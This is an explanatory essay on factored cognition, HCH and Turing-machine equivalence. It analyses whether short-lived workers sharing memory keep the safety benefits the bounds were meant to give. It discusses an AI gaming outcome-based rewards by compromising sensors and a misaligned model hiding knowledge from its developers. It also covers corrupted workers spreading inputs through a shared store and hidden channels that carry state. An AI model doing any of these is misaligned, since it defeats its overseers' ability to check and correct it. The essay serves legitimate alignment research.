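# Bounded workers with unbounded read-write memory as the equivalent of one long-running agent

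## What the claim says and why it matters for safety

Factored cognition solves a hard task by splitting it into small pieces and giving each piece to a worker who sees nothing else. The worker may be a person or a single call to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Each worker reads a limited amount, works for a limited time, returns an answer and keeps nothing afterwards. The idea became a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. Some alignment researchers hoped that many such workers could replace a long-running agent, a single system that keeps its own state throughout a long task.

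An old result about computation complicates the case for short-lived workers. If the workers share unbounded memory that any of them can read and change, together they can carry out any computation that a long-running agent could. It is not obvious how much of the case still holds.

### How workers split a task

*Factored Cognition*, from Ought, a non-profit research group that made the idea its main project, presents a thought experiment about the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes at a computer. They could answer many, but probably not one about supersymmetry if they had never heard of the field. Suppose the person has up to 100 assistants, each a copy with the same ability, motivation and 15-minute limit, but so fast that their answers arrive at once. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on, there are 10,000 helpers two levels down and a million three levels down,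 each thinking for no more than 15 minutes.

Without a limit on the number of levels, the result is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, who can consult further copies in turn. It has weak and strong variants, which differ in what the copies may send one another. HCH is an idealisation for thinking about what bounded workers could achieve if there were enough of them. Nobody can build it, but a real system would approximate it with a model that imitates the person.

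The smallest worked example in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is multiplying 351 by 5019. The top-level worker splits the problem into questions for other workers. She asks one for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. To include the remaining 5019, she asks for the sum 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019 and gives the reply, 1,761,669, as her answer. The worker who multiplied 5019 by 300 never learned that the original problem involved 351. He could have split his task further by asking for 3 × 5019 and adding two zeros to the end.

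Each worker has 15 minutes and sees only her own question, the sub-questions she has asked and the replies to them. She remembers nothing after she answers. Enforcing these limits with real people takes some arranging, because a worker who waits an hour for her helpers has in effect an hour to think. Ought prefers to stop the clock during the wait and let a different person carry on when the reply comes in. This loses any understanding the earlier worker had built up, which Ought thinks is probably acceptable "if we allow workers to add notes to the workspace". The notes are a minor convenience here, a few lines on one page, but they are already a form of memory that outlasts the worker.

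### Why short-lived workers seemed safer

The reasons for these limits were partly practical and had little to do with safety. Ought wanted to train machine-learning systems on human deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to do this was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. A thousand fifteen-minute pieces are much easier to collect than a thousand examples of someone thinking for a year. Several people also argued that the limits would make an AI system safer, but they had different dangers in mind.

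In *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun present Ought's own argument, which concerns how developers check an AI system's work. Developers can supervise outcomes, by rewarding whatever scores well at the end, or supervise the process, by judging whether each step was the right thing to do. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that a capable enough system under outcome supervision will eventually raise its score by illegitimate means, such as compromising the sensors that feed the score, if that is easier than doing the job. Developers who judge the steps do not depend on a final score that the system can game. For example, to work out whether iron supplements would help a particular person, a system might search for studies, discard those with the wrong population or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A human supervisor can check each of these steps. Process supervision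 requires short steps that make sense by themselves, so Stuhlmüller and Byun treat reducing long tasks to short ones as the fundamental problem for anyone who wants to build a system supervised this way.

They also think that a model whose aims differ from its developers' aims is most worrying when it can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to new branches of science that the developers could not follow. They think limited computation and limited neural memory lower this risk. Their claim concerns memory inside the network. Notes in an outside store are easier to inspect, at least while there are few of them and the workers write plain language. With ten million notes, a supervisor may be no better off than with an opaque network.

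Stuhlmüller and Byun were also unsure that developers would keep supervising individual steps. Training the whole system on the final result nearly always improves at least that measure, but the parts lose the separate meanings that made them checkable.

Hiding the whole task from each worker serves a different purpose: security. William Saunders (2018) explains Christiano's reasoning in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In Christiano's training scheme, a team of workers answers questions, a model is trained to imitate the team, copies of that model form a new team, and the process repeats. The fear is that some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, would corrupt a worker who read it. That worker could then pass the input on to others, and adding workers makes it more likely that at least one is corrupted. Christiano proposed letting workers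 read only inputs from a small, fixed set, so that developers could verify their behaviour on that set. He guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably unsafe. Saunders converts these figures to any two words and any seven words, respectively, from a vocabulary of 10,000.

Saunders points out that a worker who reads two words at a time can no longer use most of the implicit knowledge people apply when they see a problem whole, so somebody has to work out explicit procedures for nearly everything in advance. Writing the analysis made him more nervous about Christiano's approach.

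Oversight also becomes harder if no worker sees the whole task. Ought itself warns that every worker might act sensibly on what she sees while the computation as a whole fails for reasons that none of them can see. As a remedy, it suggests a command that lets a worker inspect the entire tree of questions and answers, piece by piece, with the help of further workers. Ought concedes that this will be hard, probably for the same reasons that it is hard to solve any complex problem by combining narrow views.

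The remaining argument, from time, is that a worker who exists for fifteen minutes cannot form a long plan and follow it. Eric Drexler comes closest to a developed version, though he was not writing about HCH. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a 2015 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he contrasts unsafe agents with low-risk tools. The agent gathers broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals and acts on plans of global scope. The tool works on an assigned problem with assigned resources and is finished when it delivers an answer. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate, describes the contrast as one between delivering bounded results in bounded time and pursuing open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

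In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler suggested keeping tools from accumulating information about the world by restarting them from a checkpoint, a saved copy of an earlier state, so that nothing a tool picks up during one task carries over to the next. He also notes that a plan takes information to represent. It follows that a restarted tool cannot keep a plan it made before the restart, because it has lost the information that represented the plan. Drexler adds that components under strong optimisation for a task "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination", because the optimisation removes everything that does not serve the task.

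The checkpoint proposal depends on forgetting, and the length of each run hardly matters. A tool could run for a month and satisfy Drexler's condition if it then lost everything, but a tool that ran for a minute and kept a record would violate it. Under what he called a "more relaxed policy", tools could accumulate the products of their tasks in compact standard forms, such as mathematical theorems or digital circuits. This is still a store, though a tightly restricted one, since a theorem has little room for a plan. Drexler also warned in 2015 that people could assemble risky systems out of safe components, and by 2019 he was writing that no bright line separates safe AI services from unsafe agents.

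### The claim, and what "equivalent" means in it

The claim is that the same bounded workers can together do whatever the long-running agent can do if they have a read-write store of unlimited size. A store is memory outside the workers that outlasts each of them, and read-write means that any worker can read and change it. The workers write down the half-finished results and intentions that the agent would keep in its own state. Each new worker reads the current state of the task, takes one small step, records the updated state and leaves. The proof goes back to Alan Turing's description of a clerk who can stop at any step and leave a note for whoever continues.

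"Can do whatever the agent can do" is ambiguous, and arguments about bounded workers often slide between its meanings. At least three are worth keeping apart:

- *Equivalent in power*: the workers can solve every problem that the agent can solve, if they have enough workers, time and notes.
- *Equivalent in cost*: they can solve those problems for roughly the same amount of labour, time and money.
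- *Equivalent in behaviour*: the system they form acts as the agent would act, aims included.

A proof that the workers and the single agent are equivalent in power does not show how much labour each needs. Ought's scheme for passing work along a chain requires that workers be able to read and write the notes within their allotted time. Suppose that reading takes 12 of a worker's 15 minutes. She has three minutes left for new work, so the chain needs five hours of labour to do what an agent with a good memory does in one. If the notes grow until they take 20 minutes to read, work stops unless someone has organised them so that each newcomer needs only a small part. The theorem still holds in that case because a suitable organisation exists in principle, but it does not establish whether workers can find it or how much effort they would need to use it.

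The equivalence also doesn't determine how the workers will behave, just as two general-purpose programming languages can compute the same things without all their programs doing the same thing. It means that *some* set of instructions would have the workers reproduce a given agent step by step. If they followed those instructions exactly, they would reproduce the agent's aims as well as its arithmetic, even if no worker shared those aims or could recognise them from her own page. But people who set up a system of workers normally give them a task and a place to keep notes, not instructions for reproducing a dangerous agent. What the workers then build up in the store could resemble the agent closely or hardly at all. It could also go wrong in ways of its own. In Saunders's account, a corrupted worker has to pass the corrupting input from one colleague to the next, but with a shared store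 she can write it down once where everyone will read it.

Keeping the senses apart also resolves an apparent contradiction in Drexler's 2019 report. One section is headed "Multi-agent systems are structurally inequivalent to single agents", which seems to deny the claim. But Drexler also grants that developers can combine stable components into fully general mechanisms, and that some combinations might behave in problematic and unexpected ways. These positions are consistent because the heading is about how a system is organised and what it pursues, while the concession is about what it can compute. Someone who accepts the proof can still agree with Drexler about behaviour, but would need evidence about actual systems of workers.

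If bounded workers share unbounded read-write memory, how much of the safety that the bounds were meant to provide remains? Does that safety depend more on limiting the memory than on limiting the workers?

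## Turing's clerk, who can stop at any step and leave a note

In 1936 a "computer" was a person employed to do long calculations by rote. Many thousands of them worked in business, government and research, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* recounts. Alan Turing, a young mathematician at Cambridge, wanted to prove that no mechanical method could tell, for every formula of a standard logical language, whether it was provable. To rule out all methods, including ones nobody had invented yet, he had to define exactly what a person working by rote can do.

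Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, started from the limits of such a clerk. The clerk writes on paper ruled into squares, which can be treated as one long strip. He has a finite stock of symbols and can take in at most a fixed number of squares at a glance. His next step depends only on the symbols in front of him and his "state of mind". Turing supposed that only finitely many states of mind matter, because if there were infinitely many, some would be so alike that the clerk would confuse them. He thought this restriction did not seriously limit what the clerk could compute, because the clerk can always avoid a complicated state of mind by writing more symbols on the paper.

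*Turing Machines*, a set of course notes from Harvey Mudd College, calls Turing's argument for a finite number of mental states perhaps his least convincing, though "not obviously wrong". But Turing also gave a second version of his analysis that does without states of mind. In it, a clerk can always break off, "go away and forget all about it", and come back later, provided he leaves a note of instructions in some standard form. Turing then imagined a clerk so desultory that he "never does more than one step at a sitting". Each note has to tell him how to do one step and write the next note.

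The symbols on the strip and the current note together record all of the computation's progress, so the clerk doesn't have to remember any of it. Turing joined the two into a single string, which he called the state formula, and each state formula determines the next.

Turing's clerk returns to his own desk, but somebody else could take his place, since he has forgotten everything about the calculation. The replacement only has to be able to read the standard form and follow the same rules. A thousand people who do one step each and never meet will reach the same result as one person who does all thousand. The rules never change during the task, and everything that does change is on the paper.

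The argument covers only work done by following rules, without insight or ingenuity. Whether a long-running human agent thinks this way is a fair question. There is much less doubt about an AI system that runs as a program on an ordinary computer, because the computer already applies fixed rules to stored symbols. If the program draws random numbers or receives messages from outside, these can be stored as more symbols.

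### The machine and the proof

Turing turned the clerk into an abstract device, now called a Turing machine. It consists of a finite set of rules that reads and writes one cell at a time on a tape without end. In the modern notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, a machine has a finite set of states *Q*, a finite set of symbols Σ, a starting state, and a transition function

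δ: *Q* × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × *Q*.

The function takes the current state and the symbol in the current cell, and gives the symbol to write there, a move of one cell left or right, and the next state. The tape's contents, the reading head's position, and the state describe the machine completely at any moment. Turing called these three the complete configuration.

The endless tape is a milder idealisation than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that only a finite number of cells are marked at any point, so one can picture the tape as a finite strip to which somebody keeps adding paper. The theory also sets no time limit, and some functions count as computable even though computing them would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

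Now give the machine's job to a line of bounded workers. The store holds the tape, a marker beside the current cell, and the name of the current state. Each worker does the following:

1. She reads the state and the symbol beside the marker.
2. She finds the one rule that applies to that pair.
3. She writes the new symbol, moves the marker one cell, replaces the name of the state, and leaves.

A short induction shows that this works. At the start, the store holds the machine's complete configuration. Suppose it still does after *t* workers. The machine's next step depends only on the state and the current symbol, and worker *t* + 1 sees both, so she makes the same change the machine would. The store therefore holds the right configuration after *t* + 1 workers. If the machine stops after *T* steps, *T* workers produce the same answer, and if it never stops, the sequence of workers never ends.

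Adding 1 to a binary number shows the whole procedure. The marker starts at the last digit and the state is "carry". There are two rules for this state. If the digit is 1, write 0, move left and stay in "carry". If it is 0, or if the cell is blank, write 1, move left and change the state to "stop". Starting from 1011, which is 11 in ordinary notation, three workers finish the job:

| Worker | Number she finds | Digit beside the marker | She writes | Number she leaves | State she leaves |
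|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1011 | 1, the last digit | 0 | 1010 | carry |
| Second | 1010 | 1, the third digit | 0 | 1000 | carry |
| Third | 1000 | 0, the second digit | 1 | 1100 | stop |

The result is 1100, which is binary for 12. No worker needed to know that the number was 11 or that they were adding 1 to it. The same two rules would add 1 to a number a million digits long.

Turing showed that workers don't need new training for each task, even though different machines have different rules. He described a universal machine, whose tape begins with a description of another machine, and which then carries out that machine's computation. In the same way, the workers can use one fixed instruction for every task, which is to look up the next rule in the store and apply it. If the list of rules is too long for one worker to read, several workers search it in turn. What they compute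 depends entirely on what someone has written in the store, so nobody could work it out from their instructions alone.

### How a small worker finds her place in a large store

The proof uses a marker that moves one cell at a time because a worker of fixed size cannot use addresses of unlimited length. If notes instead gave addresses, such as "go to cell 4,817", the addresses would get longer as the store grew, until a single one filled the worker's whole page. With addresses of at most 20 digits, the workers can reach only 10²⁰ cells. That is plenty in practice, but with any fixed limit the proof of equivalence with an unlimited machine would fail.

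Turing called the problem a fundamental point. A reader can recognise a theorem by its number at a glance if the numbers stay below about a thousand. In a very long paper, a reader who came across a reference to Theorem 157767733443477 would have to compare the number in the reference with the number on the theorem figure by figure, perhaps ticking off the digits in pencil. Recognising such a label takes a small computation, so Turing did not allow it as a single step. His clerk may shift his gaze only to squares within a fixed distance of those he has just looked at.

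The logician Emil Post independently reached almost the same model in 1936, in a paper that Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint in *Turing and Post on Computability*. His "worker" stands in one box of an endless row. He can mark the box, erase the mark, check for one, or step into the next box on either side. Instructions like "one to the left" stay equally short however long the row becomes. Post suggested in a footnote that it might be more natural to give the worker a few physical objects as pointers, which he could recognise and move from box to box.

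A pointer in the modern sense is a short label for a piece of data of any size, which a worker can pass on or open without having read all the data. Opening a pointer takes one step, whereas reaching data a million cells away takes a million one-cell moves, and so a million workers if each makes one move. But something other than the worker has to record where the pointer leads. Something also has to bring each new worker to the marker, since she cannot search an endless store for it. The device that does this holds information about the task, so it has to count as part of the store.

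### One agent playing all the workers

The two systems are equivalent in power only if the long-running agent can also do whatever the workers can do. If the workers form a line, the agent applies each worker's rules in turn. If they form a tree and ask one another questions, the agent has to do slightly more bookkeeping.

In Ought's example of multiplying 351 by 5019, the agent starts as the top-level worker and continues until it reaches the first sub-question, 300 × 5019. It puts the half-finished page on a list of pending questions and takes a clean page to answer the sub-question as a second worker. If that worker needs help with 3 × 5019, the agent adds this second page to the list too. When the agent has an answer, it takes the most recently added page off the list, copies the answer onto it and carries on from there. If every branch of the tree of sub-questions ends, the agent eventually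 returns to the first page and finishes the original question.

The list stays short. Ought's tree, with 100 helpers per worker and a cutoff three levels below the top, has 1,010,101 workers, but the agent never has to keep more than four pages at once, one for each level. The agent does have to do all the work itself, which would take about 29 years of uninterrupted labour if each worker's share takes 15 minutes. The tree can finish far sooner when helpers work in parallel.

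The agent must also use only the page in front of it. A program can do this by leaving the other pages unread. A person who played all the workers would remember that the original problem involved 351, and this memory might change their answers to the sub-questions.

Workers who share a store and act at the same time can also overwrite each other's results. Suppose the store holds the binary number 1011, or 11, and two workers must each add 1 to it. For simplicity, assume that each reads the whole number, adds 1 and writes back the result. If one finishes before the other starts, the store ends up holding 1101, or 13. If both read before either writes, both write 1100, or 12, and one addition is lost. Each worker must read before writing, so the two reads and two writes can happen in six orders, of which two give 13 and four give 12.

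The result therefore depends on timing as well as on the workers' instructions. A single agent can still reproduce any particular run if it knows the order of the reads and writes, so the parallel workers have not computed anything it couldn't. But without a record of that order, it cannot tell which of the possible runs to reproduce. The usual remedy is to make workers take turns, for example by locking a number while someone is changing it, which slows them down somewhat. The equivalence theorem applies to workers who act one at a time. The computer scientist Paulson points out in *On Turing machines* that the classical models of computation do not cover communication, and that the many models of concurrent computation are not equivalent to one another.

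### The ceiling that a limited store sets

Turing's machine has a limited controller and an unlimited tape. Limiting the tape too reduces what the machine can compute, as a simple count shows.

Suppose that workers take turns, that a worker can be in any of *w* states during her shift, and that the store holds *K* bits, including the note and the position of the marker. The state of the current worker and the contents of the store together describe the whole system. *K* bits can form 2^*K* different patterns, so the system has at most

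*w* × 2^*K*

configurations. The number of workers who have come and gone does not appear in the formula. However long the line, the system is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of possible configurations and no further memory.

Har-Peled and Parthasarathy (2009), in *Linear Bounded Automata and Undecidability for CFGs*, make the same count for a Turing machine that cannot leave a stretch of *n* cells. With *q* states and *k* symbols, it has at most *k*^*n* × *n* × *q* configurations, which is the number of possible tape contents times the number of head positions times the number of states. For four cells, two symbols and two states, that comes to 16 × 4 × 2 = 128. A machine of this size that runs for more than 128 steps must have repeated a configuration, and since each configuration determines the next, it will loop forever. Running it for 128 steps is therefore enough to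 determine whether it will stop.

If only the worker is limited, the system need not ever repeat a configuration. For example, with a few more rules, the workers who add 1 can return to the last digit and begin again each time they finish. The store then runs through 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on, and the system never repeats a configuration, although each worker is as simple as before. Turing proved that no general method can determine, for every machine with an unlimited tape, whether it will go on printing digits for ever.

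This limit on computation is extremely high. A store of a thousand characters, at eight bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, a number with 2,409 digits, so no real system would run long enough to be forced into a loop. Even when a fixed rule limits how much memory a machine may use, some questions have no general answer. Har-Peled and Parthasarathy prove that no method can tell, for every machine confined to the space its input takes up, whether it accepts any input at all. There are infinitely many inputs to try, and longer ones give the machine more memory.

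Every worker arrives in the same condition, so only the contents of the store can make one worker's starting point different from another's. Because there are at most 2^*K* starting points, a new worker can receive at most *K* bits about everything that happened before her, whether ten workers preceded her or ten million. Making the workers cleverer, or giving each of them a year instead of 15 minutes, would let each do more within her own shift but wouldn't raise that limit. This difference matters when deciding whether to limit the memory or the worker.

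The bound holds only if nothing else carries state from one worker to the next. A clerk with a tiny notebook could chalk his results on the pavement outside for his successor to read. An AI worker might send an email whose reply reaches a later worker, or leave a file in a folder that nobody clears. Anything one worker can change and a later one can observe is part of the store, even if the system's builders never meant it as memory. The formula is easy to apply once *K* is known, but it may be hard to find every place where information can persist.

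The ceiling also depends on the workers taking turns. If *m* of them are active at once, each can be in any of *w* states, and the ceiling rises to *w*^*m* × 2^*K*. Workers waiting for an answer count among the *m*, because a half-finished page stores information while its owner waits. A large tree of workers can therefore hold a lot of information at once, even without a shared store.

### What the handovers cost

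Turing had no reason to care how many notes his clerk wrote, but anyone who wants to replace a long-running agent with real workers does, because each note uses resources.

Suppose a task takes a million steps and each worker does 1,000 of them, so the task needs 1,000 workers and 999 handovers. If each note is 500 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes as one unit), the workers write 499,500 tokens of notes and their successors read the same number, which adds roughly a million tokens. If each step takes 50 tokens of work, the task itself needs 50 million tokens and the notes add about 2 per cent. If each step takes a single token, the notes double the total.

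Shorter shifts use more tokens on notes. With one step per worker, as in Turing's extreme case, the same task needs 999,999 notes, which take about 500 million tokens to write and as many again to read. Longer shifts need fewer notes, but each worker can do more before anyone else sees the result.

These figures assume that a note stays at 500 tokens. If each worker instead copies everything she has received, for fear of leaving something out, and adds 500 tokens of her own, the last worker has to read 499,500 tokens before she can begin, and all the workers together read almost 250 million. To keep the notes short, somebody has to decide at every handover what the next worker can do without. Turing's clerk never has to decide this, because his rules specify exactly what to write, and the old symbols stay on the tape, where a later clerk can go back to them.

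Turing's clerk never makes a mistake. If each of 1,000 workers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of spoiling the note, and nobody corrects the errors, the probability that the note reaches the end intact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With a million workers at the same error rate, it is practically zero. Workers can spend some of their time checking one another's notes, which adds work to each handover but doesn't require any worker to be larger.

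## A tree of workers with no shared memory

Turing's clerk depends on paper that stays on the desk after he leaves, and weak HCH has no equivalent. Its workers exchange only plain questions and answers of limited length, and a worker in one branch cannot leave anything for a worker in another. In theory, this rules out surprisingly little of what a long-running agent can do, partly because the tree of waiting workers itself acts as memory.

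### How to measure what a tree can solve

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the question. P contains the problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, which means that for a question of *n* characters, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. PSPACE limits memory in the same way but sets no limit on time. EXP allows exponential time, so the number of steps may grow like 2 raised to some fixed power of *n*.

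*Complexity Theory* (Mennicke, 2025) points out that PSPACE is larger than it may sound because a machine can reuse its memory. Suppose a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no choices and asks whether any combination satisfies a list of conditions. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to go through them. But it would need only 100 bits and a little working space, because it could write each combination over the last one.

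Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXP. A machine limited to polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations, and if it repeated one it would loop forever, so a machine that stops must do so within exponential time. A machine with exponential time can use much more memory, since 2^*n* steps are enough to fill 2^*n* cells. Most computer scientists believe that EXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, though nobody has proved it. Deciding who can force a win in Go, generalised to boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in EXP.

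The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, used these classes to compare schemes for training AI systems with human help. He assumed that the human, *H*, can solve any problem in P and nothing harder, while the model, *M*, may be arbitrarily strong. During training the human can consult the model, and each reply counts as a single step for her, however much work lies behind it. The model learns to imitate her. At the optimum, it therefore gives every question *q* the answer that she would give with its help:

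*M*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *M*).

Replacing the model on the right-hand side with another copy of the human, who consults further copies, expands the equation into the HCH tree. The equation determines an answer only if the chain of questions ends. If every worker passed her question on unchanged, any answer would satisfy the equation.

In Hubinger's terms, a scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in that class, the human has some strategy that makes any optimal model answer correctly. The human need not be able to check the answer. The definition leaves out the number of workers, the hours and the money, so two schemes that are equivalent in power may need very different resources. It also requires only that a suitable strategy exists, and people who were merely asked to be helpful might never find it.

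### Putting the whole tape into the question

The simplest strategy gives each worker a complete description of a Turing machine partway through its task. The question she receives contains the original problem, the machine's state, the symbol beside the marker and everything on the tape to the left and right of that symbol. She carries out one step. If the machine has stopped, she returns the result. Otherwise she puts the new description into a question for a copy of herself and returns the copy's answer. This is almost what Turing's clerks do with their notes, except that each worker has to copy the whole tape into the question she asks.

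The message is the only memory, so the limit on its length is also the limit on the tape. If a message can hold 2,000 characters, the workers cannot simulate a machine that fills 3,000 cells. The number of steps is not limited in this way, because the chain of workers can be as long as necessary. A worker with polynomial time can write messages of polynomial length, so the strategy can solve every problem in PSPACE.

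Each worker in this chain waits for an answer only to pass it on. She could instead leave at once and have the answer sent straight to the top. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) uses a version of this shortcut, known as tail recursion, in a proof about language models that call themselves on subtasks. Each call sees only its own context, the text in front of it. With a fixed number of contexts open at once, the calls can solve any problem that needs no more memory than one context provides. The paper also proves that a model working in a single bounded context cannot do better by any other method, such as periodically summarising its work and discarding the rest.

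### Asking about one cell at one moment

Hubinger at first credited weak HCH only with PSPACE. A commenter then sketched a proof that it reaches EXP, and Hubinger replied that he already had a version of his own. In the improved strategy nobody ever writes down the tape. The workers ask two kinds of question about it:

- What is the machine's state at time *i*, and which symbol is beside the marker?
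- Which symbol is *j* cells to the right of the marker at time *i*? (A negative *j* means cells to the left.)

A worker who gets a question of the first kind asks three questions about time *i* − 1. She needs the state and the symbol beside the marker, the symbol one cell to the left, and the symbol one cell to the right. The first answer tells her what the machine does next, and the other two tell her which symbol it will read if it moves left or right.

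For a question of the second kind, she first asks for the state and the symbol beside the marker at time *i* − 1. From these she works out the marker's move, *h*, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now *j* cells from the marker was *j* + *h* cells from it one step earlier, so she asks what that cell contained then. If *j* + *h* is 0, the machine has just written on that cell, so she works out the new symbol from the machine's rules instead. Workers can also answer questions about time 0 without asking anyone, because they all know how the tape starts.

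Take the machine that adds 1 to 1011, and ask for its state and current symbol at time 2. The worker's three questions about time 1, when the tape reads 1010 and the marker is at the third digit, bring these replies:

- The state is "carry" and the symbol beside the marker is 1.
- The symbol to the left is 0.
- The symbol to the right is 0.

The rule for "carry" and 1 is to write 0, move left and stay in "carry". She answers "carry, 0", which is right because the marker has moved to the second digit. The colleague who reported the 0 on the right had to handle the special case, because the machine had written that 0 in the previous step. The published recipe would have returned 1, the symbol from before that step. This looks like a slip, and fixing it adds no overhead.

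The worker at the top only needs a time by which the machine must have stopped. She asks for its state at that time, which gives her the verdict.

The strategy reaches EXP because even very large numbers can be written with few digits. A machine that runs for 10³⁰ steps may fill 10³⁰ cells, far more than any question could hold, but the number 10³⁰ has only 31 digits. No question needs to refer to a cell further from the marker than the number of steps. So if the running time is exponential in the length of the original problem, the times and distances have only polynomially many digits, and every question stays short enough to write.

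Each question still has to repeat the original problem. Yang and colleagues note that even when the work is split up, a worker's page must be at least as long as the input she has to read. The proof therefore does not support the hope that workers could do everything while seeing only a few words at a time, which was Christiano's protection against corrupting inputs.

Hubinger proved only a lower bound on what these schemes can do. Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound for language models that call themselves. If each context is limited to *L* symbols but any number of calls may be waiting, the system can solve only problems that an ordinary machine can solve in time exponential in *L*, as long as the model itself doesn't need more time or memory than that. This is because there are only exponentially many possible questions of length *L*, so one machine could list them all and fill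 in the answers. Even with a cleverer way of splitting the task, the tree could not solve problems outside EXP.

### The cost of working everything out again

The second strategy keeps the messages short but needs an enormous number of workers. If a worker asks three questions about time 99, three colleagues answer them, and each separately asks for the machine's state at time 98. None of them can see that the others have asked, and the duplication grows with every step back in time.

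The recipe determines how fast. Let *A*(*i*) be the number of workers needed for a question of the first kind about time *i*, and *B*(*i*) the number for a question of the second kind. Counting the worker who receives the question,

*A*(*i*) = 1 + *A*(*i* − 1) + 2*B*(*i* − 1)

*B*(*i*) = 1 + *A*(*i* − 1) + *B*(*i* − 1),

with *A*(0) = *B*(0) = 1. The first few values of *A* are 1, 4, 11, 28 and 69. After that, each further step multiplies the total by about 2.41, or 1 + √2.

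Storing each answer the first time a worker gives it removes the duplication, because no worker has to work it out again. To find the state at time 100, the workers may need three different facts about time 99, five about time 98, and so on back to 201 about time 0. Including the original question about time 100, that makes 101², or 10,201, answers to store.

| Steps the machine takes | Workers if each question holds the whole tape | Workers if they ask about single cells and store answers (at most) | Workers if they ask about single cells and store nothing |
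|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 121 | 13,859 |
| 20 | 20 | 441 | about 93 million |
| 100 | 100 | 10,201 | about 4 × 10³⁸ |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,050,625 | about 2 × 10³⁹² |

These totals are simple arithmetic from the recipe and do not appear in Hubinger's proof. They leave out the worker at the top, and the last column ignores the case in which a worker can skip her second question. Skipping it can reduce the total a good deal, but the growth stays exponential. For a machine that moves right at every step, the growth factor is still about 2.25.

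At a billion calls a second, 4 × 10³⁸ calls would take about 10²² years, for a computation that a person with pencil and paper could finish in an afternoon. Even 100 steps is very few for a problem in EXP, where the number of steps can be exponential in the length of the question. Without stored answers, the number of workers is then an exponential of an exponential. Yang and colleagues find the same for their own version, in which separate calls ask for the state, the marker's position and the contents of a cell. Their upper bound on the number of calls grows fourfold with each step. They also note that storing answers outside the model reduces the number of calls to a single exponential.

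The table of answers counts as a store, though a very restricted one, because each worker can write only the answer to her own question. If copies always answer the same question in the same way, looking up an answer tells a worker only what a fresh copy would have told her. People and language models often answer the same question differently, so the table gives every worker whichever answer was recorded first. One mistake about time 1 can then spoil every later result that depends on it.

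### The pile of half-finished pages

Even without a table of answers, weak HCH has memory in the pages of workers waiting for a reply. These pages form a stack, a pile in which the last page added is the first to come off. When workers ask about single cells, a question about time 100 leads to one about time 99, and so on down to time 0, so about a hundred half-finished pages may be waiting at once. For a machine that runs 10³⁰ steps, about 10³⁰ pages may be waiting.

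Yang and colleagues call the length of the longest single page "local space" and the total length of all the pages "global space". A limit on message length restricts local space but not global space, so workers that can read only a short page can solve problems that need far more memory than a page holds.

In *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers* (1971), Stephen Cook studied a machine with a limited workspace and an unlimited stack. If the workspace has size *S*, and *S* is at least about the logarithm of the length of the question, the machine solves exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can solve in time exponential in *S*. In weak HCH, the workspace is the active worker's page, and the stack is all the workers who are waiting. With pages of polynomial length, Cook's theorem gives EXP, while the same workspace without the stack gives PSPACE.

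*Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (2013) recounts another of Cook's results from 1971, that a linear-time program can compute the outcome of some stack machines that run for exponential time. The program is faster because it stores the results of repeated pieces of work and reuses them. *Memoization for Unary Logic Programming* (2015) explains why this is possible. Until the machine removes the top level of its stack, its behavior cannot depend on anything below that level. So the first time it goes from a given state and top symbol to removing that level, it can record the result and jump straight there next time. Likewise, a worker's answer depends only on the question, not on which worker is waiting for it.

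A stack is a weaker memory than Turing's tape because the workers can reach only the top page. To return to an earlier page, they have to finish every page above it, and only the answers from those pages remain. A second stack would give them a complete tape, since they could keep the cells left of the marker on one stack and the cells right of it on the other. With only one stack, they cannot leave messages for workers in other branches. A worker who has read something corrupting can affect the rest of the tree only through the answer she gives to the person who asked. Strong HCH, which lets workers pass pointers, goes further than EXP because pointers let them get around the limit on what a message can hold.

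### What the proofs mean for real workers

In the comments debating Hubinger's results, one commenter argued that the existing safety arguments for HCH don't show that anything people could build would be safe. Those arguments are about HCH at its optimum, where it would solve problems outside P (assuming, as most experts do, that PSPACE is larger than P). The commenter assumed that no physical machine can solve such problems, so nobody can build HCH at its optimum.

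Another commenter replied that P was only a stand-in for what a human can do. On that reading, the first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems humans cannot, which is much less plausible. The same commenter accepted that trained models will not be optimal, but thought it useful to know what would happen if they were. They compared this to trusting a learning algorithm more when someone has proved that it would reach the best policy under ideal conditions.

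Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum do not necessarily carry over to real models. He did not think this counted against the schemes, only that people need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. But nobody in the discussion offered such a guarantee, and the amount of recomputation suggests that a real system may be far from the optimum. Hubinger's optimal model avoids the recomputation only because it is assumed to answer every sub-question correctly in one step. A real model would have to learn those answers in training, or the system would have to run the tree to compute them.

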